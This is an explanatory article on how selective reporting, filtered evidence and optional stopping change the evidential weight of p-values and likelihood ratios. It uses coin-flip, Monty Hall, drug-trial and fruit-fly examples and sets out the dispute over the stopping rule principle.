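# How selective reporting can make stronger-looking experimental results weaker evidence

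## How can the same result mean different things?

Selective reporting means showing some research results and withholding others because of what they found. A researcher who publishes three striking experiments and withholds nine dull ones has said nothing false, and each of the three may be careful work, but a reader who takes them at face value will be too confident. How strongly a result supports a hypothesis depends partly on how it came to be reported, and simple probability is enough to calculate how much difference this makes.

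A mixed record, in which some studies succeed and others fail, may deserve more trust than a perfect one. Francis (2013), in *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias*, points out that experiments on a real effect should sometimes miss it because samples vary. An unbroken run of successes can therefore mean that someone has left out the failures. Lakens and Etz (2017), in *Too True to be Bad*, showed that six studies can be strong evidence that an effect exists even if only three succeed. Explaining why requires a few definitions and a rule for updating beliefs.

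### What a p-value measures

Suppose a researcher tests whether a drug lowers blood pressure by giving it to half of her patients, giving the other half a dummy pill, and comparing the average blood pressure of the two groups. The *null hypothesis* is that the drug has no effect. Even if it is true, the two averages will differ a little by chance. The *p-value* is the probability, if there is no effect, of a result at least as extreme as the one she observed. A p-value of 0.03 means that 3% of such trials of a useless drug would produce a gap at least this large. Most fields call a result *significant* when its p-value is below 0.05, so one in twenty trials of a useless drug will give a significant result.

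Whoever calculates a p-value starts by assuming that the drug does nothing, so the 0.03 cannot be read as a 3% chance that the drug is useless. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how more than 15,000 students, clinicians, researchers and statisticians interpret such numbers, and found misreadings of this kind in every group. To work out the probability that the drug is useless, a reader also needs to know how often the study would succeed if the drug worked, and how plausible the drug was to begin with.

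*Power* is the probability that a study gives a significant result when the effect is real. It grows with the size of the effect and the number of participants. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%, but many fall far short. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues, 2015) calculates that 80% power requires 280 people in each group for an effect of the size typical in social psychology. With 20 in each group, which is considered normal in some areas of psychology, the power is 16%.

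### From prior odds to posterior odds

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the reported data are if the effect is real than if it is not. (Many authors write "Bayes factor" for much the same thing.) It does its work through the odds form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds on the hypothesis before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. In an example from *The Waves and the Sigmas* (D'Agostini, 2016), a ratio of 100 gives posterior odds of 100 to 1 if someone thought the two hypotheses equally likely. Someone who started at odds of 1 to 100 would need a ratio of 10,000 to reach the same posterior odds.

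A significant result from a study with 80% power and a 5% threshold has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, meaning it is 16 times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not. If such studies test 1,000 hypotheses, half of them true, they will produce 400 significant results from the 500 true hypotheses and 25 from the 500 false ones, a ratio of 16 to 1. A reader who began at even odds should now put the probability of a real effect at about 94%.

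A non-significant result from the same study has a 20% probability if the effect is real and a 95% probability if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 4.75. It counts against the effect, but by much less than a significant result counts in favour, so a mixed set of results can still favour the effect. Likelihood ratios from separate studies multiply, so two significant results and one non-significant result give 16 × 16 / 4.75, or about 54 to 1. Lakens and Etz get 38 to 1 for three significant results in six studies. Both figures assume 80% power, an actual false-positive rate of 5%, and a reader who sees every study.

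A significant result is weaker evidence when the study had lower power. At 25% power, it multiplies the odds of a real effect by only 5, even though the p-value may be identical. Since power cannot exceed 100%, significance at the 5% threshold alone can never multiply the odds by more than 20. That is not much for a far-fetched hypothesis. If the odds start at 1 to 24, one significant result at 80% power raises them to only 1 to 1.5, so the effect is still less likely than not.

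Geneticists' first studies linking genes to diseases used ordinary significance thresholds, and many of the findings did not replicate. Bayarri and colleagues recount that in 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium put the prior odds on any given link at 1 to 100,000, assumed 50% power, and wanted posterior odds of 10 to 1. That requires a likelihood ratio of a million, and so a significance threshold of 0.0000005. The consortium reported 21 links at that threshold, and virtually all have held up.

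The 16 to 1 ratio, though, applies only when a reader knows nothing about the result except that it was significant. A reader who has the actual data should use them, and the ratio can change a lot. In a Thai trial of an HIV vaccine with 16,395 participants, 74 people who received a placebo became infected, against 51 who received the vaccine. The trial had 45% power at a 5% threshold, so learning only that the result was significant gives a ratio of 0.45 / 0.05, or 9 to 1. But significant results include those that barely pass the threshold and those that pass it easily, and this one barely passed. Using the actual result and the study team's expectations about the vaccine, Bayarri and colleagues get 4 to 1, and no set of expectations would raise it to 9 to 1. They also give an upper limit that depends only on the p-value. Under fairly broad conditions, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed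 1 / (−e × p × ln p), where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. That limit is about 2.5 to 1 for a p-value of exactly 0.05 and about 8 to 1 for 0.01.

### Ten flips of a coin

In the Thai trial, someone who reads the full data knows more than someone who reads only the one word. Two readers can also receive exactly the same words and be right to draw opposite conclusions. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) shows this with a coin that lands on one side two times in three, and that side is equally likely beforehand to be heads or tails. Someone flips the coin ten times out of sight and truthfully announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

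A head is twice as probable from the heads-favouring coin (2/3 against 1/3), so each head a listener learns of doubles the odds in favour of that coin, and each tail halves them. Suppose the speaker chose the fourth, sixth and ninth flips in advance and would have announced them whether they were heads or tails. Then the listener has learned only of three heads, and the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1.

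Suppose instead that the speaker mentions every head and only heads. The other seven flips must then be tails. The odds that the coin favours heads double three times and halve seven times, which leaves them at 1 to 16. Zack Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, gives the probability that the coin favours heads as 0.89 in the first case and 0.06 in this one.

The same announcement can be stronger or weaker evidence if the speaker follows a different rule for what to report. Yudkowsky mentions a speaker who decides in advance to announce those three flips only if all ten together make the heads-favouring coin more than 98% probable. That takes at least eight heads, so at least five of the seven unmentioned flips must also have been heads. This is 12.6 times as probable with the heads-favouring coin, and combined with the three announced heads it gives odds of about 101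 to 1 in that coin's favour. Another speaker might simply want the listener to believe the coin favours heads, and so announce three randomly chosen heads whenever there are at least three. The tails-favouring coin gives at least three heads in ten flips 70% of the time, and the heads-favouring coin nearly always does, so the announcement favours the heads-favouring coin by only 1.4 to 1.

The *reporting rule* is the rule someone uses to choose which results to show. On LessWrong, the online forum that carries both essays, evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis is called *filtered evidence*. A listener who knows the reporting rule is not misled by it, since each calculation above is correct for its own rule. A listener is misled by guessing the rule wrong, and more data will not correct the mistake. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time.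 Ten thousand flips will still produce about 100 tails, and a speaker who reports only those can convince a trusting audience that the coin strongly favours tails.

Filtered evidence still has value. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing an unwelcome argument just because its author selected it. Someone who already knows a dispute well has probably heard the best points on their own side, so they have no reason to imagine that every opposing argument leaves out further points in their favor. The warning applies much less to a newcomer who has heard only one side.

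### When being told a fact is as good as the fact

Grünwald and Halpern (2003) state in *Updating Probabilities* that hearing a true statement justifies the same update as learning the fact itself only if the speaker was equally likely to make the statement in every situation where it is true. For example, 128 sequences of ten flips have heads in the fourth, sixth and ninth places. A speaker who chose those places in advance would report heads there in all 128, so the listener can treat the report as the plain fact. A speaker who lists every head would report exactly those three in just one of the 128, the sequence where the other seven flips are tails.

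The answer to the Monty Hall puzzle depends on the same condition. A game-show contestant hoping to win a car picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened either of the others, and would have opened door 3 perhaps half the time. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so the contestant should switch. The same goat would mean something different if the host followed another rule. If he always opens door 3, whatever is behind it, the goat leaves the other two doors equally likely to hide the car. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the car, switching always loses.

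Grünwald and Halpern conclude that the condition holds rather rarely. They trace the question to 1970s statistical work on missing and selectively reported data, where it also matters most in practice.

### Reporting rules in research

Thomas Lumley (2014), in *My likelihood depends on your frequency properties*, describes two scientists: Alice, who collects data, and Bob, who can only read her papers. Alice measures many quantities. When the data favour a real effect strongly enough, she publishes the likelihood ratio. Otherwise she writes only that there was not enough evidence. Her own conclusions are sound because she has seen all the data. But if Bob uses the ratios she publishes and ignores the other results, he will in the end believe in every effect she studies, true or false. To avoid this, he needs to know how strict her criterion for publishing a ratio is and how often real and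 unreal effects would meet it. Bob has this problem even though Alice discloses her failures and leaves out only their details. Since she already reports likelihood ratios, using them instead of p-values would not by itself solve it.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value depends on every assumption behind its calculation, including that nobody chose to present it because it was small. A tiny p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false, or that someone ran many tests and reported only the best result. The American Statistical Association similarly says in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) that p-values that researchers select for passing a threshold are "essentially uninterpretable" unless readers know how many analyses there were and how the researchers chose among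 them. Readers don't have to guess at this when researchers report every study, whatever it found.

Results can influence a researcher's decisions at several points. After one study, she may use its results to decide whether to run another. Partway through a study, she may look at the data and decide whether to continue collecting, which statisticians call *optional stopping*. Once the data are in, she decides which studies, measurements and analyses to report. The coin example involved only this last decision, because the speaker always made ten flips. The others need separate treatment, since Bayarri and colleagues argue that optional stopping badly biases p-values but does not change the likelihood ratio of the full data.

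## How can a row of weaker p-values be better evidence than a row of stronger ones?

Suppose two researchers each present three studies of the same drug. The first reports p-values of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.04 (row A), and the second reports 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 (row B). If both researchers have shown every study they ran, row B is more than 200 times as strong as row A as evidence that the drug works. But if the reader thinks there is even a 5% chance that the second researcher kept running studies and showed only the successes, row A can be the better evidence.

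### The strength of a single p-value

A result's exact p-value gives a more precise figure than the 16 to 1 that applies to any significant result at 80% power. The calculation uses each result's z-score, which is the measured effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in the measurement). If the drug does nothing, the z-scores of repeated studies form a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The tests here are one-sided (only results in the predicted direction count), so any z-score above 1.645 has a p-value below 0.05. If the drug works, the curve has the same shape but a higher centre. At 80% power the centre is 2.49, because 80% of the curve then lies above 1.645.

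The likelihood ratio for a result is the height of the second curve at that z-score divided by the height of the first:

likelihood ratio = exp(−(z − 2.49)²/2) / exp(−z²/2) = exp(2.49z − 3.09)

| p-value | z-score | Likelihood ratio if the researcher shows every result | Likelihood ratio if the researcher repeats the study until it is significant and shows only that result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
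| 0.10 | 1.28 | 1.1 | (never shown) |
| 0.04 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 15 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 3.09 | 99 | 6.2 |

A p-value of 0.10 very slightly favours the drug, even though it is not significant, because its z-score of 1.28 is a little closer to 2.49 than to 0.

The last column is the third divided by 16. A researcher who repeats a study until it succeeds will eventually have a significant result whether or not the drug works, so the reader can learn only from where the result falls among the significant ones. If the drug works, 80% of studies are significant, so a given significant z-score is 1/0.80, or 1.25, times as common among the results shown as among all results. If the drug does nothing, only 5% are significant, so the same z-score is 20 times as common among the results shown. Dividing 20 by 1.25 gives 16.

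After this correction, a p-value of 0.04 is evidence against the drug, by about 4.5 to 1. In a study with 80% power, a drug that works usually gives a much smaller p-value than 0.04, while a useless drug's significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. The result is evidence for the drug only if the p-value is below about 0.009.

The p-value itself can be corrected in a similar way. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, proves that if readers see only p-values of at most 0.05, they can divide the one they see by 0.05 to get a valid p-value. So 0.04 becomes 0.8, and 0.01 becomes 0.2. The proof covers all the commonly used tests.

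### The two rows

If both researchers ran three studies and showed all three, the reader can multiply the likelihood ratios. Row A gives 3.5 × 1.1 × 3.5, or about 14 to 1. Row B gives 14.8 × 14.8 × 14.8, or about 3,200 to 1, because the ratio for a p-value of 0.01 is 14.8. Row A's ratio is lower than the 54 to 1 that Lakens and Etz get for two successes in three because both of its successes barely passed the threshold.

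Now suppose the researcher behind row B repeated the study until three results were significant, and reported only those three. This takes 60 studies on average if the drug is useless and fewer than four if it works, but the reader sees three successes either way. Dividing by 16 for each of the three studies brings row B down from 3,200 to about 0.8 to 1, which is very slight evidence against the drug. Selection doesn't always weaken the evidence this much. Three p-values of 0.001 would still give about 235 to 1, even from a researcher known to hide all failures.

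### When the reader has to guess the reporting rule

Readers rarely know which rule a researcher followed. Let *s* be the probability, in the reader's view before seeing the results, that the researcher is selective in this way and would run studies until three succeeded. Otherwise, the researcher would run three studies and show them all. Averaging over the two possibilities gives:

likelihood ratio for row B = 3,227 × [(1 − s) + s/0.80³] / [(1 − s) + s/0.05³]

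The selective researcher can't produce row A, so its likelihood ratio stays the same whatever *s* is.

| Reader's probability that the researcher is selective (*s*) | Row A (0.04, 0.10, 0.04) | Row B (0.01, 0.01, 0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 14 | 3,200 |
| 1% | 14 | 40 |
| 3% | 14 | 14 |
| 10% | 14 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 14 | 1.2 |
| 100% | (impossible) | 0.8 |

A 1% suspicion that the researcher is selective is enough to cut row B from 3,200 to 40. If the drug is useless, a researcher who runs three studies and shows them all will get three significant results only once in 8,000 times, while a selective researcher will show three every time. So if one researcher in a hundred is selective, that one will produce about 80 times as many rows of three significant results for useless drugs as the other 99 combined.

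The 0.10 in row A has little direct effect on the odds that the drug works, but it rules out selective reporting, because a selective researcher would have hidden it. Suppose the reader starts with even odds that the drug works and a 10% suspicion that the researcher reports selectively. Row A lowers that suspicion to zero, while row B raises it to 33%. After row B there is still an 18% chance that the drug is useless, and in nearly all of those cases the researcher was selective.

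Adding more studies to row B soon weakens the evidence. With *s* at 10%, one p-value of 0.01 gives 5.2 to 1, two give 5.6, three give 4.4, six give 2.1, and ten give 0.9. Each extra success is good evidence for the drug if the researcher is reporting everything, but it is even stronger evidence that the researcher is reporting selectively.

Bayarri and Berger (1998), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis of Selection Models*, studied this uncertainty about the reporting rule more generally. In one of their examples, a journal publishes results significant at the 0.05 level, but also accepts a result significant at the 0.1 level if the editors find it exceptionally important. Readers can't know how often the editors make this exception. Bayarri and Berger point out that when there are many results, the reader's assumption about the reporting rule may affect the conclusion considerably more than the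 prior does.

They also calculated what happens as the data grow. Suppose someone wants to estimate a population's average but sees only measurements above a cutoff, and knows only that the cutoff is between 0.8 and 1.2. If five measurements average 2, the best estimate of the population average is anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5, depending on the cutoff. With 50 measurements, it is between 0.82 and 1.22. The range never gets narrower than 0.4, the width of the uncertainty about the cutoff, no matter how many measurements there are.

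Readers can't always work out the reporting rule from the results. In an example from *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025), true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, so half are negative. For each result, researchers work out the probability that the true effect is positive and use that as their probability of reporting the result. The reported results then have exactly the distribution they would have if every true effect were positive and researchers reported everything, even though the true effect is negative for a third of them. In such cases, readers have to get *s* from elsewhere, such as measurements of how common selective reporting is in the field.

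### How much depends on the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the selective researcher can keep running studies until three succeed. If the number of attempts were limited, a useless drug would sometimes fail to produce three successes, so a row of three would be somewhat better evidence than the table suggests.

It also assumes that *s* is the same whether or not the drug works. This may be wrong, since researchers with disappointing results have more reason to hide some of them. But the error would make little difference, because the result depends mainly on the probability of selective reporting if the drug is useless. If that is 10%, and researchers with working drugs are never selective, row B gives 4.0 to 1 instead of 4.4.

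The assumed size of the effect matters more. The p-values in the two rows are fixed, but a reader who expects a smaller effect will think the studies had lower power, and will get different likelihood ratios from the same p-values:

| Power | Row A, full reporting | Row B, full reporting | Row B, researcher known to be selective | Value of *s* above which row A is stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
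| 95% | 0.6 | 830 | 0.12 | 18% |
| 80% | 14 | 3,200 | 0.8 | 3% |
| 50% | 45 | 1,670 | 1.7 | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 210 | 1.7 | 0.1% |

At 95% power, row A is evidence against the drug, since a study that powerful should nearly always give a p-value much smaller than 0.04 or 0.10. At lower power, a real effect would usually produce mediocre p-values, so row A becomes stronger evidence for the drug, and less suspicion of selective reporting is enough to put it ahead of row B. A reader who is unsure of the effect size can average over the four rows of the table with equal weight. Under full reporting, row A then favors the drug by 21 to 1 and row B by about 1,490 to 1, but row B falls to 1.1 to 1 if the researcher is known to be selective.

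The p-value of the reported failure matters too. If it had been 0.50 instead of 0.10, row A would be evidence against the drug, at about 0.6 to 1. The row would still show that the researcher reports failures, but the failure would outweigh the two successes.

The most fragile assumption is that a selective researcher never shows a failure. Suppose instead that such a researcher hides 99 failures out of 100 and stops after showing three results. With *s* at 10%, row A then gives 2.2 to 1 and row B gives 7.4 to 1, and row B stays ahead whatever *s* is. If the drug is useless, about a third of this researcher's rows will contain two successes and one failure, compared with only 0.7% of rows from someone who runs three studies and shows them all. Row A is therefore no longer evidence that its researcher reports everything, so it loses its advantage.

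Researchers could also exploit readers who trust a report more when it includes a nonsignificant result. They might run studies until they had two significant results and one p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, then report only those three. If the reader knew the researchers had done this, row A would be 32-to-1 evidence against the drug.

A long record with many unimpressive results can be just as misleading. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, consider someone promoting a new machine-learning algorithm who tests it on many datasets and chooses which to report. They prove that even if the algorithm is no better than the old one, this person can make it look significantly better while reporting nearly half of the datasets. Requiring more datasets makes this easier. For example, if someone reports the best 50 of 100 results for an algorithm with no advantage,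 only about five will be significant on their own, so the record will look mixed. But the 50 z-scores will average about 0.8, which gives a combined p-value of around one in a hundred million.

Komiyama and Maehara tried this with real data. They compared two standard methods on 66 datasets, and one of them, gradient boosting, did better on most. By choosing which datasets to include, they could still produce a significant result in favour of the other method.

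### The probability of a report

The principle behind these calculations dates back at least to a 1977 paper by A. P. Dawid and J. M. Dickey, *Likelihood and Bayesian Inference From Selectively Reported Data*. A reader observes a report, so the relevant likelihood is the probability of getting that report, which depends on the reporting rule as well as the data. Statisticians then built selection models, which describe the reporting rule as a probability of publication for each possible result. Early versions, such as Larry Hedges's 1984 model, used a single cutoff at p = 0.05. In *Selection Models and the File Drawer Problem*, Iyengar and Greenhouse (1988) recommended trying a range of plausible rules to see how much the conclusions change.

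Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, give the general formula. The probability of a published result, for a given true effect, is

(probability of the result) × (chance that a result like it is published) / (chance that a study of this effect is published)

In a likelihood ratio, the middle term cancels because it depends only on the result, not on whether the effect is real, but the last term remains. If a journal publishes only significant results, a study's chance of publication is 80% if the effect is real and 5% if it isn't, so the reader divides the likelihood ratio by 16. If the journal also publishes one in ten non-significant results, the chances are 82% and 14.5%, and the reader divides by 5.7. The same division applies to every published result, significant or not. So if both rows came from this journal, row B would still be stronger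 evidence than row A by the same factor. Row A can be better evidence only because the reader is unsure which rule the researcher followed.

Statisticians have long disputed whether this correction is needed. In 1994 Dawid argued that someone using Bayes' rule has already taken all the data into account, and so can ignore how the question was selected. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes him as writing that "for a Bayesian, the face-value approach is fully valid". Senn (2008) called Dawid's analysis "penetrating but also rather disturbing".

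*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes one of Senn's examples, in which a company tests many compounds and wants to estimate the true effect of the one with the best result. The true effects have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the measurement error has a variance of 4. The best estimate for any compound is then a fifth of its measured effect. The winner needs no further correction, because this reduction already allows for lucky measurements.

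Mandel and Rinott (2007), in *On statistical inference under selection bias*, explain that Dawid's argument holds if each attempt tests a different effect, but fails if all the attempts test the same one. Suppose that half of 1,000 drugs work, and that researchers test each drug once with 80% power and publish the significant results. About 18 of the 500 working drugs will have p-values between 0.035 and 0.045, and so will five of the useless ones. All 23 get published, so a reader who sees a p-value of about 0.04 should put the odds that the drug works at 3.5 to 1, as if there had been no selection. If the researchers instead retest each drug until it gets a significant result, all 1,000 drugs end up with a published one, and the p-value is near 0.04 for about 22 of the working drugs and 100 of the useless ones. The odds are then 0.22 to 1, so the reader does have to divide 3.5 by 16.

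In Mandel and Rinott's own example, scientists each run 20 trials and consult a statistician only if they get no successes or one. The statistician initially considers all success rates equally likely, so his 95% range is 2.5% to 97.5%. Then a scientist reports one success in 20. If every scientist is measuring the same success rate, he learns very little from this, and his range becomes 6% to 98%. If each scientist is measuring a different one, his range becomes 1% to 24%, the same as it would be without selection.

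Publication bias and p-hacking can differ in the same way. *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (Moss and De Bin, 2019) compares an editor who rejects non-significant studies with a researcher who can rework any study until it is significant. When the editor rejects a study, the next submission is about some other effect, whereas the researcher stays with the same effect and changes the result. In the example of the 1,000 drugs, the editor publishes 400 studies of working drugs and 25 of useless ones, while the researcher publishes 500 of each.

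The reader had to divide because rows A and B were about a single drug. When results are about many different effects, a reader can instead use the whole collection to estimate how large true effects tend to be, and judge each result against that. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, did this with 326,060 z-scores from the abstracts of medical papers. In one trial, patients treated to clear the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA from their bodies got fewer infections than patients who received only education about it (p = 0.03). Chen, Guan and colleagues estimate that there is at least a 90.7% chance that the true effect is in the reported direction, but only about a one in three chance that an exact repeat of the trial would be significant in that direction. These estimates assume that once a z-score is above 2.1, its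 size doesn't affect whether it appears in an abstract. This fails if researchers calculate 20 z-scores and put only the largest in the abstract.

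## Does it matter why a researcher stopped, or ran another study?

Row B lost its strength because of studies the reader never saw. But researchers also make many choices after seeing results and still report everything. A researcher may check her data halfway through, decide to recruit more patients, and then publish every patient's result. Statisticians have argued since at least the 1950s about whether readers should trust her report less than if she had fixed the number of patients in advance.

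In 1990 the physicist E. T. Jaynes posed the problem with a story, which Yudkowsky (2008) quotes in full in *Beautiful Probability*. Two researchers try the same treatment in different hospitals. One has money for 100 patients and will stop there whatever the results. The other has staked his reputation on the treatment and will keep going until the data show a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both stop after 100 patients, and each had 70 cures.

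### One result, two p-values

Jaynes did not define "definitely". Suppose the second researcher checks the results after every 20 patients and stops if a treatment with a 60% cure rate would do at least that well no more than 2.5% of the time. The first researcher's p-value is the probability that a treatment with a 60% cure rate cures at least 70 of 100 patients, which is 0.025. In the second researcher's trial, a treatment with that cure rate has a probability of about 0.06 of passing at least one of the five checks by the hundredth patient. The first result is significant and the second is not, although the patients did equally well.

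The likelihood ratio is the same for both researchers. To compare a cure rate of 70% with one of 60%, a reader multiplies by 0.7/0.6 for each cure and by 0.3/0.4 for each failure, so 70 cures and 30 failures give 8.7 to 1 in favour of 70%. The second researcher's stopping rule multiplies the likelihood under each cure rate by the probability that he would stop exactly where he did. Given his patients' results, that probability is 1 whatever the true cure rate, because his rule required him to continue after 20, 40, 60 and 80 patients, when his counts were too low, and to stop after 100. If he had instead tossed a coin at each check to decide whether to continue, both likelihoods would be multiplied by the same factors of one half, which would cancel in the ratio.

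A p-value can depend on the researcher's rule for stopping, even if the researcher isn't trying to get a particular result. Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, uses an example from the statistician L. J. Savage, in which two biologists catch fruit flies to find out whether white-eyed and red-eyed flies are equally common. One plans to stop at 12 flies and the other at the third red-eyed fly, and both end up with nine white-eyed and three red-eyed. The first biologist's p-value is 0.07 and the second's is 0.03. A p-value includes the probabilities of more extreme results that did not happen, and these differ between the two plans. The first biologist could not have caught more than 12 white-eyed flies, but the second could have caught 50 before the third red-eyed one.

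The *stopping rule principle* is the claim that the same data support a hypothesis equally strongly regardless of how researchers decided when to stop collecting them. The principle holds if they measure evidence by likelihood ratios, but not if they use p-values.

### Looking more than once

Researchers who use p-values have good reason to care about stopping rules. Suppose someone tests a useless drug, checks after each batch of patients, and stops as soon as an ordinary test gives a p-value below 0.05. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how often this produces a significant result, and Sanborn and Hills (2013), in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, reproduce the figures:

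| Number of looks at the data | Probability of a significant result for a useless drug |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| no limit | 100% |

The probability grows slowly because each look reuses the patients from earlier looks, but it approaches 100% as the looks continue. Whatever the current data show, a researcher can enroll so many more patients that the earlier ones hardly matter, and the next test then has a new chance of about 5% of reaching significance. Someone with enough time and money can do this repeatedly.

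A researcher can avoid the problem by planning when to look at the data and using a stricter significance threshold at each look. With five looks, a threshold of about 0.016 each time keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. The researcher has to follow the plan, and the reader has to know what it was.

### How often a likelihood ratio can mislead

A researcher can't guarantee a high likelihood ratio for a nonexistent effect by continuing to collect data. If there is no effect, the probability that the ratio ever reaches *k* to 1 in favour of an effect is at most 1/*k*, however often she checks the data and however long she continues.

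This is because each sequence of results at which the ratio first reaches *k* is at least *k* times as probable if the effect is real as if it is not. At most one of these sequences can happen in any experiment, so their probabilities add up to at most 1 if the effect is real, and therefore to at most 1/*k* if it is not.

Yudkowsky's coin lands on its favoured side two times in three, so each head doubles the odds that it favours heads and each tail halves them. Someone who wants to show that it favours heads could keep flipping until there have been four more heads than tails, which multiplies the odds by 16. If the coin favours heads, this will happen sooner or later. If it favours tails, the probability that heads ever lead by one is 1/2. Each further gain of one has the same probability, so the probability that heads ever lead by four is 1/16.

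If 1,000 people with each kind of coin try this, all 1,000 with heads-favouring coins will succeed, and so will about 62 with tails-favouring coins. That ratio is 16 to 1, the same figure each successful person would announce. Although they all wanted the same answer, a listener who believes them will be right 16 times out of 17.

### The dispute

Edwards, Lindman and Savage concluded in 1963 that a researcher may stop collecting data when tired, out of money, or convinced the point is proved, and that the data mean what they would have meant under any other plan. Wagenmakers, Gronau and Vandekerckhove argue in *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* (2019) that everyone outside statistics already treats evidence this way. A detective doesn't discount the clues in a murder case just because she meant to keep looking until she had a suspect.

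Sanborn and Hills agree that the likelihood ratio keeps its meaning under any stopping rule. They object that the 1/*k* guarantee depends on assumptions that psychology experiments seldom meet, such as that one of the two hypotheses is true. In their example, one hypothesis is that a coin lands heads 75% of the time and the other is that it lands heads 25% of the time, but the coin is fair. The ratio is then 3 raised to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails, and with a fair coin that difference will eventually reach any value, positive or negative, if the flipping continues. Someone who checks the ratio after every flip from the 20th to the 200th can, more than half the time, get 100 to 1 for whichever hypothesis he prefers. Even if the coin lands heads 55% of the time, which is closer to the first hypothesis, someone who favours the second can reach 10 to 1 for it in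 55% of attempts if he has no limit on flips.

Psychologists often compare theories that are both partly wrong. Sanborn and Hills simulated experiments on forgetting in which memories faded partly by an exponential curve and partly by a power law, while the researchers tested one pure curve against the other. If the researchers checked the results after each participant, from the 20th to the 200th, a supporter of either theory could get 100-to-1 evidence for it in more than half of the experiments by choosing when to stop.

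The other assumption is that the true hypothesis is a precise one. "The drug has no effect" is precise, but "the drug has some effect" covers many possible sizes, and calculating a likelihood ratio requires a probability for each size. A common default is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, measured in units of the spread between people, which makes effects as large as 1 unremarkable. Suppose the real effect is only 0.1. After 100 observations with an average of exactly 0.1, the ratio is about 6 to 1 in favour of no effect, because 0.1 is much closer to zero than to most of the effects the bell curve makes probable. After 1,000 observations with the same average, it is nearly 5 to 1 the other way. A researcher who hopes to show that the drug does nothing can stop at 100 and will get 6 to 1 or better in nearly half of such studies, whereas if the guarantee held, this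 would happen in at most one in six.

The guarantee still holds against false claims of an effect. If the drug does nothing, a researcher trying to show that it works reaches 10 to 1 at most one time in ten, even with the default curve. Optional stopping with likelihood ratios is therefore fairly safe for claims that an effect exists, but less safe for claims that there is none.

In 2014, Jeffrey Rouder used simulations to reply to Sanborn and Hills, and to similar criticism from Yu and colleagues. He generated many experiments with no effect and many with effect sizes drawn from a bell curve. Each ran until the odds favored an effect or no effect strongly enough, or until it reached its maximum number of observations. Among experiments that ended at any given odds, the ratio of real effects to null effects matched those odds.

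de Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, repeats the simulations in a chapter written with Peter Grünwald, and accepts the result. Her objection is to what it covers. Rouder's proportions come out right on average over all the effects in the bell curve, much as a weather forecaster's 70% can be right on average over many days. A researcher studies one drug with one effect, and usually chose the bell curve because the software offers it, without believing that real effects follow it. For a fixed effect that is small, as in the example above, the announced odds can be wrong in the same direction again and again. Some default choices even depend on the stopping rule. A standard recipe due to Harold Jeffreys gives the biologist who nets 12 flies a different prior from the one who waits for a third red-eyed fly, so the two would reach different conclusions from the same flies. De Heide finds the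 trouble with optional stopping most severe for defaults like these.

Both sides' mathematics is correct. Rouder and Wagenmakers show that the odds are right for someone who believes the prior, while Sanborn, Hills and de Heide show how often the odds are wrong when the prior was chosen for convenience. A reader can check how much the choice of prior matters by redoing the calculation with a narrower curve, as Sanborn and Hills recommend. In the example with an effect of 0.1, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the odds in favor of no effect from 6:1 to about 1.5:1.

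### Should reliability count as evidence?

Error statisticians, the best known of whom is the philosopher Deborah Mayo, reject the principle even when every assumption holds. They think data support a hypothesis only if the procedure that produced the data would probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it were false. A researcher who will keep going until he gets the result he wants is not using such a procedure.

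Fletcher restates this argument without p-values, so that people who don't use them can't dismiss it for relying on them. He calls an experiment unreliable if it is likely to confirm a false hypothesis. He then asks that very unreliable experiments not be able to confirm anything strongly, or that two experiments with the same data but very different reliability not count equally as evidence, or both.

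In another of his fly examples, a biologist wants to show that 60% of flies are white-eyed when in fact half are. She stops as soon as her data favour 60% over 50% at all, or after seven flies, which gives her a 73% chance of ending with data that favour 60%. Another biologist catches one fly and stops, and has a 50% chance. If each catches a white-eyed fly first, both stop with identical data, and anyone who accepts the stopping rule principle must treat the two results as equal evidence.

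They are equal but very weak evidence, however. One white-eyed fly favours 60% over 50% by 1.2 to 1, and the persistent biologist can never finish with more than that. A reader who goes by the ratio will often lean slightly the wrong way, but seldom far. If the biologist had to reach 16 to 1, she would mislead people at most one time in 16. The argument has more force in the cases Sanborn and Hills describe, where the odds can strongly favour the wrong hypothesis.

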